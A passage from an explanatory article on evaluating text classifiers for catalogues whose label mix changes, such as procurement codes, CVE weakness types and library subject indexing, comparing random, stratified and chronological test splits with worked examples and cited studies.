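# Validating and reporting text classifiers for catalogues whose label distribution changes

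## Classifying the entries of a catalogue that keeps changing

Text classification is the task of assigning one or more labels from a predefined list to a piece of text. It is often used for catalogues, which are growing collections of text entries that all need labels before anyone can search, count or prioritise them. Librarians, buyers and security analysts have long labelled entries by hand and still label some that way. A classifier is a program that learns from these labelled entries to predict labels for new ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the reference label, which is the label that a person or institution recorded.

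Procurement offices code what they buy with the United Nations Standard Products and Services Code (UNSPSC), a hierarchy of goods and services that the United Nations Development Programme owns. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) quotes typical purchase lines, such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4", each of which needs an eight-digit code.

Security teams work from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entries, which are public notices of single software flaws. Analysts label these entries with a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). In an example from *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026), a description of a program that writes outside its allotted memory has the label CWE-787.

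The German National Library indexes books with terms from the GND, an authority file that covers persons, places, works and topics and is shared across the German-speaking countries. In *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (XMLC stands for extreme multi-label classification, or classification with very long label lists), Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) put the number of potential concepts in the GND at 1.4 million.

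The Publications Office of the EU tags every EU law with several concepts from EuroVoc, a thesaurus of about 7,000 terms. *MultiEURLEX* (2021), a collection of 65,000 of these laws in 23 languages, has labels as broad as "agri-foodstuffs" and as narrow as "fruit".

These catalogues keep changing while classifiers are in use. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 4,275 new CVE entries in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. The German National Library's *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing* (2025) reports that the library's machine indexing handles about 170,000 publications a year. *Large Scale Product Categorization using Structured and Unstructured Attributes* (Krishnan and Amarthaluri, 2019) describes a Walmart catalogue in which products are added and removed every day and the category tree changes more slowly. Weakness types change too, and MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema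 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) lists 16 additions and three deprecations in a single release. Anyone relying on a classifier for such a catalogue needs to know how well it will classify the entries that arrive next, but can measure its performance only on those that have already arrived.

### What a test score estimates

Developers split their labelled entries into three non-overlapping sets. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to compare settings, such as the choice of algorithm or the score above which the system assigns a label. They use the test set only after those choices are final, to measure the score they report.

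The third set, the test set, is needed because choosing settings by their validation scores fits them to the validation set. Someone who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score will on average be too high. Test scores become too high in the same way if developers repeatedly use the test set to make choices.

*Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, a random split. For a model that sorts German-language publications into broad subject categories, the library randomly assigns 85% of its full texts to training, 10% to testing and 5% to validation, so each category makes up about the same share of each set. Kähler and colleagues, from the same library, hold out four sets, two of them only for development.

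None of these entries needs a classifier, of course, since a librarian has labelled them already. The quantity of interest is the accuracy on future entries:

A = probability that f(x) = y, when the pair (x, y) comes from p_future

Let A be the probability that the classifier f assigns the reference label y to an entry with text x, when entries are drawn from p_future, the distribution of entries still to come. The test score is the share of n test entries that f labels correctly. These entries come from a distribution p_test, which may differ from p_future. If the two distributions are the same and the entries are independent, the test score is an unbiased estimate of A with standard error √(A(1 − A)/n).

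That error can be very small. Dixit and colleagues have a test set of 36,325 vulnerabilities, and at an accuracy of, say, 80%, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points. But the formula has no term for the difference between p_test and p_future. A bigger test set narrows the interval but doesn't reduce that difference, which may well be the larger error in a changing catalogue.

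### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

There are two ways to factor the joint distribution of texts and labels:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(y) is the label mix, the share of entries that carry each label. The factor p(x|y) describes the texts under a given label, p(x) describes all incoming texts, and p(y|x) gives how likely each label is to be right for a given text. The name of a shift depends on which factor changes and which stays the same.

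Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Imagine a state agency that, in a year of bad wildfires, orders far more respirators than usual. The lines for respirators read as they always did, and there are simply more of them. This sounds harmless, but it alters the best answer for any text that could go either way. Suppose the line "MASK DISPOSABLE 20CT" makes up 2% of the lines coded as respiratory protection and 1% of those coded as painting supplies, and ignore all other codes. If respiratory protection accounts for 20% of purchases and painting supplies for 80%, Bayes' rule gives

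p(respiratory | text) = (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 1/3

and the classifier should answer "painting supplies". With shares of 60% and 40% the same calculation gives 3/4, and it should answer "respiratory protection". Nobody has redefined anything. A classifier that learned the old mix will keep giving the old answer.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Poley and colleagues explain that the German National Library classifies digital publications from their full text and some print publications from their tables of contents. If the library classified many more print books this way, tables of contents would make up a larger share of the classifier's input. The correct category for any given text would not change, but the model may have been trained on few tables of contents, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

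Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes because people now judge the same text differently. An analyst might once have filed the out-of-bounds write under CWE-119, the broad class for buffer overflows. MITRE, which runs the list, now marks CWE-119 as "Discouraged" and asks for the most specific type that fits, so the same description should get CWE-787. Practice seems to be changing. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), discouraged types account for 5.42% of the assignments to the 25 top-ranked weaknesses, down from 10.19% a year earlier. MITRE changed its counting method between the two years, but it reports a decline under the old method too.

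Label shift also changes p(y|x), as with the masks, but only for texts that were already ambiguous and only through the factor p(y). Concept shift can also change p(y|x) for texts that were unambiguous.

The literature uses these names loosely. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, study the classification of laws and biomedical articles when policy changes, conflicts or pandemics alter how often each label occurs. They call this concept drift. *MultiEURLEX* uses the term in the same way and compares label frequencies as evidence. By the definitions above, both papers measure a change in the label mix.

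In practice the shifts occur together, most clearly in the vulnerability catalogue. According to Epoch AI, the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE entries in February 2024 and began issuing them for thousands of old bug fixes. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, GitHub's entries rose from 785 to 4,313, while those from Patchstack, which reports flaws in WordPress plugins, fell from 3,219 to 1,828. Much of GitHub's growth came from assigning CVE numbers to older advisories. Organisations differ in the software they cover and the words they use, so a change in who issues the entries shifts both p(y) and p(x).

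The people who assign the labels have changed as well. The US standards institute, NIST, used to aim to analyse every entry, but since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised those that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). More of the weakness types now come from the organisations that publish the entries, and MITRE suspects that some high-volume publishers have their own labelling habits, which would change p(y|x).

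Unlabelled entries alone cannot show which shift has occurred, because they give information only about p(x), the distribution of the texts. A sharp rise in texts about WordPress plugins could come from a new label mix or from new wording under the old mix. It also doesn't show whether, or how much, the labels assigned to the same texts have changed.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and their averages

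Some tasks are single-label, meaning that every entry gets exactly one label. Classifying purchase lines is usually a single-label task, and so is assigning the library's broad subject categories. In a multi-label task, the number of labels varies from entry to entry. The laws in *Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification on EU Legislation* (2019) have an average of five labels, and the books in the test set of Kähler and colleagues have an average of about four.

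For single-label tasks the simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = number of entries with the right label / number of entries

Accuracy works badly when there are many labels and each entry carries a few of them. One could count every yes-or-no decision about every label, but a program that assigned nothing to any law would then be right 99.9% of the time, since a typical law lacks all but five of the 4,271 concepts in use. So people count three outcomes for each label and leave out the correct refusals. True positives (TP) are entries that rightly received the label, false positives (FP) those that wrongly received it, and false negatives (FN) those that should have received it and did not. Then

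precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the system is used. Kähler and colleagues point out that a system that writes to the catalogue without review needs high precision, whereas one that makes suggestions to a librarian does better with high recall.

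With many labels, somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. The micro average adds up the counts over all labels first, so that every decision has equal weight:

micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

The macro average computes F1 for each label first and then takes the plain mean over the L labels, so that every label has equal weight:

macro-F1 = (1/L) · ΣF1

The choice can decide what a reader comes away believing. Take an invented set of 1,000 vulnerabilities with three weakness types, and a classifier that sends every entry it gets wrong to the commonest type:

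| Weakness type | Entries | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 900 | 900 | 20 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SQL injection | 90 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Race condition | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy and micro-F1 are both 98%. They are always equal in a single-label task, because each mistake is one false positive and one false negative. Macro-F1 is 0.64, and it is the only one of the three that gives a reader reason to suspect that the classifier has never recognised a race condition. This is why Gupta reports macro-F1 beside accuracy for purchase lines. The weakness of macro-F1 is that ten entries out of a thousand determine a third of it.

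### The long tail

Real label lists have a few very common labels and a very large number of rare ones. A chart of their frequencies, from most to least common, falls steeply and then runs almost flat in a long tail. In *Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification on EU Legislation*, 4,271 of the roughly 7,000 EuroVoc concepts appear as labels on the 57,000 laws, and only 2,049 appear on more than ten.

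Rare concepts are hard to evaluate as well as to learn. The same collection sets aside 6,000 laws for testing. A concept that appears on ten laws in the whole collection would appear about once in a random test set of that size. With only one example, its measured recall must be either 0 or 1, and neither is a reliable estimate. More than half of the concepts in use appear on ten laws or fewer.

In the extreme case, labels occur in the test set but have no training examples, and Kähler and colleagues call these zero-shot labels. The usual kind of classifier cannot assign them because it can only predict labels that appear in its training data. Methods that match words in the text against the names of the labels can assign them. Poley and colleagues report that the German National Library uses both kinds of method.

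A coarser list of categories has fewer rare ones. UNSPSC codes have two digits for each of four levels. In the example on Dublin Core's *United Nations Standard Products and Services Code* page, the code for cats is 10-10-15-01, for live plant and animal material, live animals, livestock, and cats. The California purchase orders that Gupta studies use 13,399 codes at the lowest level and 56 at the highest. Readers therefore need to know which level a classifier's score refers to in order to interpret it.

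### Where practitioners part

People who run these systems agree on the formulas but disagree about much of the rest, starting with which entries to test on. Each choice reflects a guess about how future entries will resemble past ones. The German National Library draws its test texts for the subject categories at random. Dixit and colleagues train on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and test on those from 2024. Gupta uses four splits: one random, one chronological, one that keeps identical item texts on the same side, and one that holds back entire suppliers. Another option is to publish a dated series of scores, one for each period, instead of a single score.

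They also differ over whether a shift can be corrected without new labels. In the example of the masks, anyone who knew the new shares could correct the old classifier's output by multiplying each label's probability by p_new(y)/p_old(y) and rescaling the results to sum to one. This leaves open whether the new shares can be estimated from unlabelled entries, and whether p(x|y) ever stays stable enough for the correction to be valid.

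Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction. Many organisations accept predictions above some threshold and send the rest to a person. This works only as long as the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right. A threshold set on last year's entries may let through many more errors on this year's.

The last disagreement is over how much rare labels should count. A procurement office that wants totals by category can accept a poor score on codes it uses twice a year, but a library indexes a book under an obscure term for the few readers who will look for it. The chance that an annotator records a label that applies, called the label's propensity, may also be lower for obscure terms. If so, some of the classifier's apparent mistakes are correct labels that the annotator left out.

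## The case for random test sets

The argument for holding out entries at random depends on the entries being exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If this is true of all entries, including future ones, then a held-out entry and a future entry are related to the training set in the same way, and the classifier is equally likely to label either one correctly. The score on the held-out entries is therefore an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future ones. The entries don't have to be independent for this to hold, although the standard error given earlier assumes that they are.

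Using a random test set to estimate accuracy on future entries assumes that training, test and future entries are exchangeable. Shuffling makes the test entries exchangeable with the training entries, however the catalogue grew, but it can't do the same for entries that don't exist yet. Defenders of random splits can reply that every other split also needs an assumption, usually a more specific one, about how future entries will differ from past ones.

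A single random split can still, by chance, make a classifier look better or worse than it is. The usual remedy is K-fold cross-validation, in which developers divide the entries into K equal parts (folds), train K times, each time testing on the part left out, and average the results. This changes what they are estimating. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes the error of one fitted model from the average error of the fitting procedure over all the training sets it might have received. The first matters to a library about to install a particular classifier. Repeated splits are most useful for estimating the second, which matters to someone deciding which of two methods is better.

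### Twenty random splits of one newspaper

The best-known demonstration comes from part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers compared taggers on one fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* articles, called the standard split. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that some of the progress was due to chance in how the articles were divided. They chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each with a claim to the best score at the time, and got six of them to run.

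They came close to the published accuracies on the standard split and reproduced the ranking. They compared the taggers with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that exactly one of two taggers gets right. If the taggers are equally good, each should get about half of these words right, as in a series of coin tosses. Every difference was statistically significant, including the small one between two taggers from 2011, LAPOS (97.22%) and the Stanford tagger (97.35%).

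Then they made twenty random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Most of the ranking stayed the same. Flair, the newest tagger, beat the runner-up significantly in all twenty splits. But the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS significantly in only one. On OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it never did, and it scored lower than LAPOS in fourteen of the twenty splits. Someone who used only the standard split would have reported an improvement over LAPOS that mostly disappears with random splits.

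The twenty splits reuse the same sentences, so these counts only roughly indicate how often one tagger would outperform another. Szymański and Gorman (2020) followed up with a Bayesian method that uses cross-validation on several data sets to estimate the probability that one model is better than another, or that the two are practically equivalent.

One result from the original experiment counts against random splits. Accuracy was slightly higher on them than on the standard split, and Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the test set. Shuffling spreads the sentences of such a document across the training and test sets, a problem that is worse in catalogues where whole texts repeat.

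### Keeping rare labels in the test set

A purely random draw can miss a rare label altogether. Imagine that a library has 1,000 indexed books, four of them about beekeeping, and holds out 200 at random. The probability that all four end up outside the test set is

(800/1000) · (799/999) · (798/998) · (797/997) ≈ 0.41

If the library holds out only 100 books, the probability that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.66. Recall for beekeeping is then 0/0, and if the classifier correctly never assigns the label, so are precision and F1. A macro average that includes an undefined value is itself undefined. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, observe that researchers usually avoided this problem by deleting the rare labels, which treats those labels as unimportant.

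For single-label data, an easy fix is stratified splitting, which draws test entries at random within each label so that every label makes up the same share of the test set as of the whole collection. This does not work when entries have several labels, because moving an entry to the test set for one label moves its other labels too. Treating each combination of labels as a single label can leave too few entries per group to split. In one collection that Sechidis and colleagues examined, 16,105 entries had 15,806 different combinations, so nearly every group would contain a single entry.

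Their alternative, iterative stratification, balances each label separately:

1. Calculate how many entries each subset should receive, in total and for each label.
2. Find the label with the fewest entries still to assign.
3. Put each of those entries in the subset that is furthest short of its target for that label. If there is a tie, choose the subset that needs the most entries overall, and if there is still a tie, choose at random.
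4. After each placement, reduce that subset's targets for every label the entry carries. When the label has no entries left to assign, go back to step 2.

Rare labels go first because a bad split of a few books can't be repaired later, whereas a common label has plenty of entries left to correct the balance. Suppose beekeeping is the rarest label, with four books. With a 20% test set, training should get 3.2 of them and testing 0.8. The first three go to training, which leaves training 0.2 short and testing 0.8 short, so the fourth goes to testing and the label is sure to appear in the test set.

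With a 10% test set, the targets for a label with four books are 3.6 books for training and 0.4 for testing. After three books have gone to training, it is still 0.6 short of its target and testing is 0.4 short, so the fourth book goes to training as well. Because the method reproduces proportions and 0.4 of a book rounds down to zero, the label is certain to be missing from the test set. A plain random draw would include at least one of the four books about a third of the time.

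Sechidis and colleagues tested random sampling on 13 collections. On 1,702 Enron emails with 53 labels, random ten-fold cross-validation left 95 of the 530 fold-label pairs without an example, compared with 47 for iterative stratification. Scores also varied most from fold to fold under random sampling, on almost every measure. They concluded that people should stop using it for multi-label data. The missing labels seem to support that conclusion, but the smaller variation under stratification is weaker evidence than it looks, since folds made to be alike will give similar scores. The documentation of scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold*, a standard tool for the single-label case, describes stratification as solving "an engineering problem rather than a statistical one".

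*A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017) extends the method to also balance pairs of labels. The Python package *iterative-stratification* makes the original version available to scikit-learn users.

Very long label lists need a faster method. Merrillees and Du (2021), in *Stratified Sampling for Extreme Multi-Label Data*, start from a random split and improve it by moving entries between the two sets. In each of 50 rounds, every label gets a score between −1 and 1 for how far the share of its entries in the test set is from the target. If the target is 20%, a label with 60% of its entries in the test set scores 0.5, because 60% is halfway from 20% to 100%. A label with 5% there scores −0.75. An entry's score is the sum of its labels' scores, with the sign reversed for entries outside the test set, so a high score means that its labels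 are overrepresented in its current set. The program moves some of the highest-scoring entries to the other set and recalculates the scores, moving fewer entries each round to avoid overshooting.

On EURLex-4K, a collection of EU legal documents with 3,993 labels, the four ways of splitting left very different shares of the labels out of the test set:

| Split | Labels missing from the test set |
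|---|---|
| Supplied with the collection | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.8% |
| Iterative stratification | 29.2% |
| Swapping | 12.3% |

Iterative stratification did no better than random splitting here, perhaps partly because of the rounding shown in the beekeeping example. It was also slow, taking over eight hours on one collection of Amazon products, while swapping took less than four minutes.

Including the rare labels lowers the score. For Parabel, a classifier built for long label lists, the share of entries whose top-ranked label was correct fell from 81.9% on the supplied EURLex-4K split to 79.1% on the swapped one. On a collection with 670,000 labels, it fell from 44.7% to 37.3%. Merrillees and Du attribute this to rare labels being harder. However, their program enlarges the test set when that helps it include more labels. This leaves less training data, which could explain some of the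 drop. The larger test set also accounts for some of the added labels.

All of these methods give the test set the same label mix as the whole collection. This is an advantage only if future entries will have the same mix.

### Scores on new samples

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied to Gorman and Bedrick that random splits are too easy. On seven language tasks, they compared scores on several kinds of split with scores on new samples, meaning data from similar sources on which a user would expect the system to work. The new sample was the last year of headlines for news classification, and the tweets from the day after the training data ended for emoji prediction.

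They also tried two deliberately unfair splits. One puts the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. The other, the adversarial split, is meant to make the training and test sets as different as possible by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to turn one collection of points into the other. Finding the most extreme split is computationally infeasible, so they approximated it by representing each text as a point, picking one at random, and taking its nearest neighbours as the test set. They used everything else for training and validation, so the model was tested on a whole neighbourhood of texts it had never seen. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

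Most of the scores below are error reductions, (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the system's score and b is the score of a trivial baseline such as random guessing. A perfect system gets 1, and one that only matches the baseline gets 0. The translation quality row shows ordinary error, so a higher number is worse in that row.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
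| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: which word is present | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: are two words swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

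The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. It also did not always rank systems correctly, which is what Gorman and Bedrick wanted it to do. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their tagger, which chooses the tags of a sentence jointly, accuracy fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

It is less clear that the adversarial split is the better substitute. Søgaard and colleagues report that its mean squared difference from the new samples is 0.011, against 0.030 for random splits and 0.015 for the split by length. But most of the random split's disadvantage comes from the two probing tasks, which test what information a model's representation of a sentence contains. Without them, the table's figures give about 0.004 for the adversarial split, 0.005 for random splits and 0.009 for the split by length. The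 new samples for the probing tasks also came from a different collection of books, so they may reflect a change of source more than the passage of time.

News classification and emoji prediction are closer to the work of a catalogue, but their results differ on whether the adversarial or the random split better predicts performance on new samples. For news, the score on new samples was 0.618, much closer to the adversarial split's 0.634 than to the random split's 0.681. For emoji, the score on new samples was 0.091, closer to the random split's 0.125 than to the adversarial split's −0.040, which is worse than guessing. New tweets evidently don't all fall in one region unlike the training data. The split by length, meant to be hard, was easier than the random one on both tasks.

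None of this contradicts the exchangeability argument, which applies only if its assumption holds. Szymański and Gorman had already made their estimates conditional on "a representative sample of a coherent population of data sets". Søgaard and colleagues quote that phrase and deny that real samples fit it. They first recommend collecting several independent test sets, and suggest biased splits for people who can't.

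### Choosing a split by its purpose

Søgaard has since co-written a paper that takes a milder position, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026). They reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the complaints about evaluation in them into 22 kinds. They conclude that the choice between random and adversarial splits depends on the purpose of the evaluation and that there is "no one right answer". They also looked at the checklists that authors fill in for two leading venues, ACL and NeurIPS. Both have a question about the details of the training and test split, but neither has one about whether the test is meant to sample typical inputs or to probe for failures.

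Unusual splits are now very easy to make. In November 2026, Larson and Shah released a Python library with 31 ways of splitting a data set (*Splytters*, 2026). Some make the test set unlike the training set, some make the two as similar as possible, and others match their distributions. The paper measures the effects in balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each label. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type, the most damaging method lowered balanced accuracy by 36.1 points from the random split's 87.2%. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the adversarial methods lowered it by 0.5 to 33.2 points.

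A test set can also differ greatly from the training set without being harder. On SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, one splitting method produced training and test sets that a program could tell apart almost perfectly, but accuracy didn't fall. The method had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, and the classifier classified both about equally well.

Larson and Shah measure how far scores fall relative to a random split, but they don't establish which split comes closest to the score on later data. They warn that with 31 splitting methods to choose from, it is easy to find one that makes a model look bad or good, and they advise reporting the random split alongside any other. Perhaps the best practical argument for random splits today is that they leave the developer very little to choose, and a second team can repeat the procedure and expect a similar score.

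Random test sets also give a good estimate of how accurate a classifier will be on more entries like those already collected, which is sometimes all anyone needs to know. For example, a procurement office might have 200,000 uncoded purchase lines and have its clerks code 20,000 of them, drawn at random. The random draw makes the remaining 180,000 lines exchangeable with the coded ones, so a score from a random test set will carry over to them, within sampling error. Repeated texts do no harm, since they are just as common in the backlog. The score might not carry over if the clerks had coded the easy lines first, and it is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on next year's purchases.

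## The case for testing on later entries

Once installed, a classifier labels only entries that arrive after its training data ends. The argument for a chronological split is that a test should reproduce this condition. A random split doesn't, because it trains the classifier on entries from the same weeks as the test entries and from later years.

A random split can hide how poorly a classifier handles words that enter the catalogue after it is trained. In *Automated Software Vulnerability Assessment with Concept Drift*, Le, Sabir and Babar (2021) studied vulnerability descriptions in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST publishes its analyses of CVE entries. They counted an average of 7,345 new terms a year in the descriptions, and 14,684 in 2017. The word "Android" first appeared in 2008, so a classifier trained at the end of 2007 would have had to label the first Android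 flaws without having seen the word in training. With a random split, the classifier would have trained on most of the Android entries before being tested on the rest.

The chronological split assumes that the catalogue will keep changing at about the same pace as before. If texts and labels change as much after installation as they did between the training and test periods, the test score will still apply. This assumption is weaker than exchangeability, because a catalogue that never changes also meets it. It can still fail, for instance if a large new supplier joins the week after the test period ends.

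### Choosing the dates and freezing the catalogue

The first step is to decide which date to sort by, because most entries have several. A vulnerability has a year in its CVE number, a publication date and the date an analyst labelled it. Dixit and colleagues describe their training entries as published in 2022 and 2023, but they assign years by CVE number, and an organisation can reserve a number one year and publish the entry the next. The safest choice is usually the date when the classifier would have had to label the entry.

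Even that date can mislead if some entries reach the data set late. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model built only from clinical trials that had ended. When the researchers sorted the trials by start date, short trials were overrepresented in the validation and test sets because longer ones that began at the same time were still running, so they sorted by completion date instead. A catalogue with a labelling backlog has a similar problem, because its newest labelled entries are those that analysts chose to label first or could label quickly. Waiting until the test period is almost fully labelled helps. Dixit and colleagues seem to have waited long enough, since 94.4% of the valid 2024 entries met their criteria for text and labels, compared with 90.7% for 2023 and 85.9% for 2022.

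The cut-off date determines how far ahead the classifier has to predict. An office that retrains every January should test on about a year of later entries. A full year also evens out seasonal differences, which can be large. Huang and Paul (2018) found in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification* that F1 on a collection of economic news dropped by around 10 points when the training and test articles came from different seasons. A single cut-off date can still be unrepresentative. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of click prediction, random splits clearly overstated how well models ranked items at one cut-off but hardly did so at another.

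If a language model's original training text included the test entries, perhaps with their labels, the test doesn't measure how well the model would classify future entries, even if it was fine-tuned only on older ones. Dixit and colleagues used Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model whose training text reportedly ends in October 2023, before any of their test entries. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a model from 2026 will need newer test entries.

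The last step before training is to freeze a copy of the catalogue. NVD analysts revise labels after publication, so the same split of the live database could give a different score every month. Dixit and colleagues used a fixed release from 5 October 2026. This makes their scores repeatable, but the training labels include corrections made after the cut-off.

### Where the validation set goes

The validation set belongs between the other two:

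training ≤ t₁ < validation ≤ t₂ < test

Here t₂ is the cut-off date and t₁ is some earlier date. Developers then choose the settings that work best on entries newer than the training set. Huang and Paul recommend taking both validation and test data from the end of a collection, because they saw better results on future data when they tuned on later data. Le and colleagues repeat this process over several years and average the results. For example, they might train on entries up to 2010 and validate on those from 2011, then move the dates forward a year.

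If developers instead draw the validation set at random from the training years, they bring back the problem that the chronological test set was meant to solve. The validation score comes out too high, and settings that do well by memorising the product names and stock phrases of those years look better than they will prove on later entries.

Dixit and colleagues drew their validation set at random from the 2022 and 2023 entries. Their fine-tuned model predicted the right severity for 76.3% of 1,000 entries from that set, but for only 69.9% of the 2024 entries. The standard error for 1,000 entries is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They also used those 1,000 entries to pick the best of five saved versions of the model, which will have widened the gap slightly. Validation accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and they suggest that training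 for longer might help. It might help on entries like those from 2022 and 2023, but a validation set from late 2023 would have been better evidence about accuracy on the 2024 entries.

It is less clear that random validation leads people to choose worse models. Le and colleagues tested this on seven properties of vulnerabilities, such as severity and whether an attack works over a network. For four of the seven, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the later test score by more than year-by-year validation did, and in the worst case its error was 4.7 times as large. Yet the models it selected did about as well on the test set, scoring 0.002 higher on average.

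A late validation set also has a drawback, because it takes the newest entries away from training, and those are probably the ones most like the test entries. Cai and Ye (2025) measured this effect in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, using tables of numbers and categories rather than text. When they kept the test set late but drew the validation set at random, performance rose by an average of 2.2% across eleven methods. The scores also became less stable, with their standard deviation rising by an average of 154%.

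Their own solution is to validate on the oldest entries and train on all later entries up to the cut-off. This gained just as much, and the standard deviation grew by only 17%. It relies on change looking much the same backwards as forwards, which is doubtful for a catalogue that keeps gaining new words. A simpler solution is to choose the settings with a late validation set, then retrain with them on everything before the cut-off.

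### Laws, biomedical articles and rumours

Chalkidis and Søgaard provide the most useful comparison of random and chronological splits. They fine-tuned the same type of model on both kinds of split for three collections: 36,500 UK laws, 65,000 EU laws and 100,000 biomedical articles. Each collection had a short list of broad labels and a longer list of narrower ones. In the chronological split of the EU laws, training ends in 2010, validation runs from 2010 to 2012, and the test laws date from 2012 to 2016. The models were small versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, so the differences between the splits are more interesting than the absolute scores, which are out of date.

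| Collection | Labels | Micro-F1, random | Micro-F1, chronological | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, chronological | Label-mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 18 | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 8 |
| UK laws | 69 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 5 |
| EU laws | 20 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 9 |
| EU laws | 100 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 7 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 29 |
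| Biomedical articles | 112 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 5 |

For the laws, the chronological scores are 7.5 to 12.2 points lower for every average and label list. With 100 labels, micro-F1 for EU laws falls from 77.6 to 68.4 and macro-F1 from 49.8 to 40.4. The biomedical scores barely change with 16 labels and drop by at most 3.3 points with 112. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest this is because the biomedical collection has more training data and plenty of examples for most labels. The second reason seems more plausible, since 80,000 training articles are not vastly more than 55,000 EU laws.

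The last column seems to make the biomedical result stranger. Chalkidis and Søgaard measured the Wasserstein distance between the training and test label mixes for each split, then divided the chronological split's distance by the random split's. The ratio is highest for the biomedical task, at 29, even though the score on that task hardly changed.

But this ratio doesn't measure absolute distance. Under a random split, the two label mixes differ only by chance, by an amount that depends on the size of the sets and on the labels. Suppose 20% of the training entries carry some label, and its share rises to 25% in later entries. In a random test set of 10,000 entries, the label's share would typically differ from 20% by 0.4 percentage points, so the five-point rise is about 12 times the chance difference. In a random test set of 400 entries, the share would typically differ by 2 points, and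 the same rise would be only 2.5 times the chance difference. The biomedical label mix therefore changed much more than it would have by chance, but it may not have changed more than the label mix of the EU laws. Even a large change in the mix does little harm if the texts leave no doubt about their labels.

A random split is more likely to overstate a classifier's performance on social media posts, because many of them are about the same events. Posts about one event share names and phrases, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. A classifier that does well on such a split may do worse on rumours about events that were not in its training data. For this reason, *It's about Time* (2023) repeats the tests on four rumour-detection benchmarks with chronological splits.

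Random splits also don't always rank methods correctly, as Søgaard and colleagues found with their tagger. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026), which uses daily diaries, random splits sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from tests on future days or on people the model had not seen.

### Predicting next year's vulnerabilities

Das, Serra and colleagues (2021), in *V2W-BERT*, tested one system on both a random split and a split by date. The system estimates whether a CVE description matches the definition of a CWE weakness type. They had 82,382 labelled entries. For the first test, they held out a random 20% of each type. For the second, they trained on entries from 1999 to 2017 and tested separately on entries from 2018 and entries from 2019 to May 2020.

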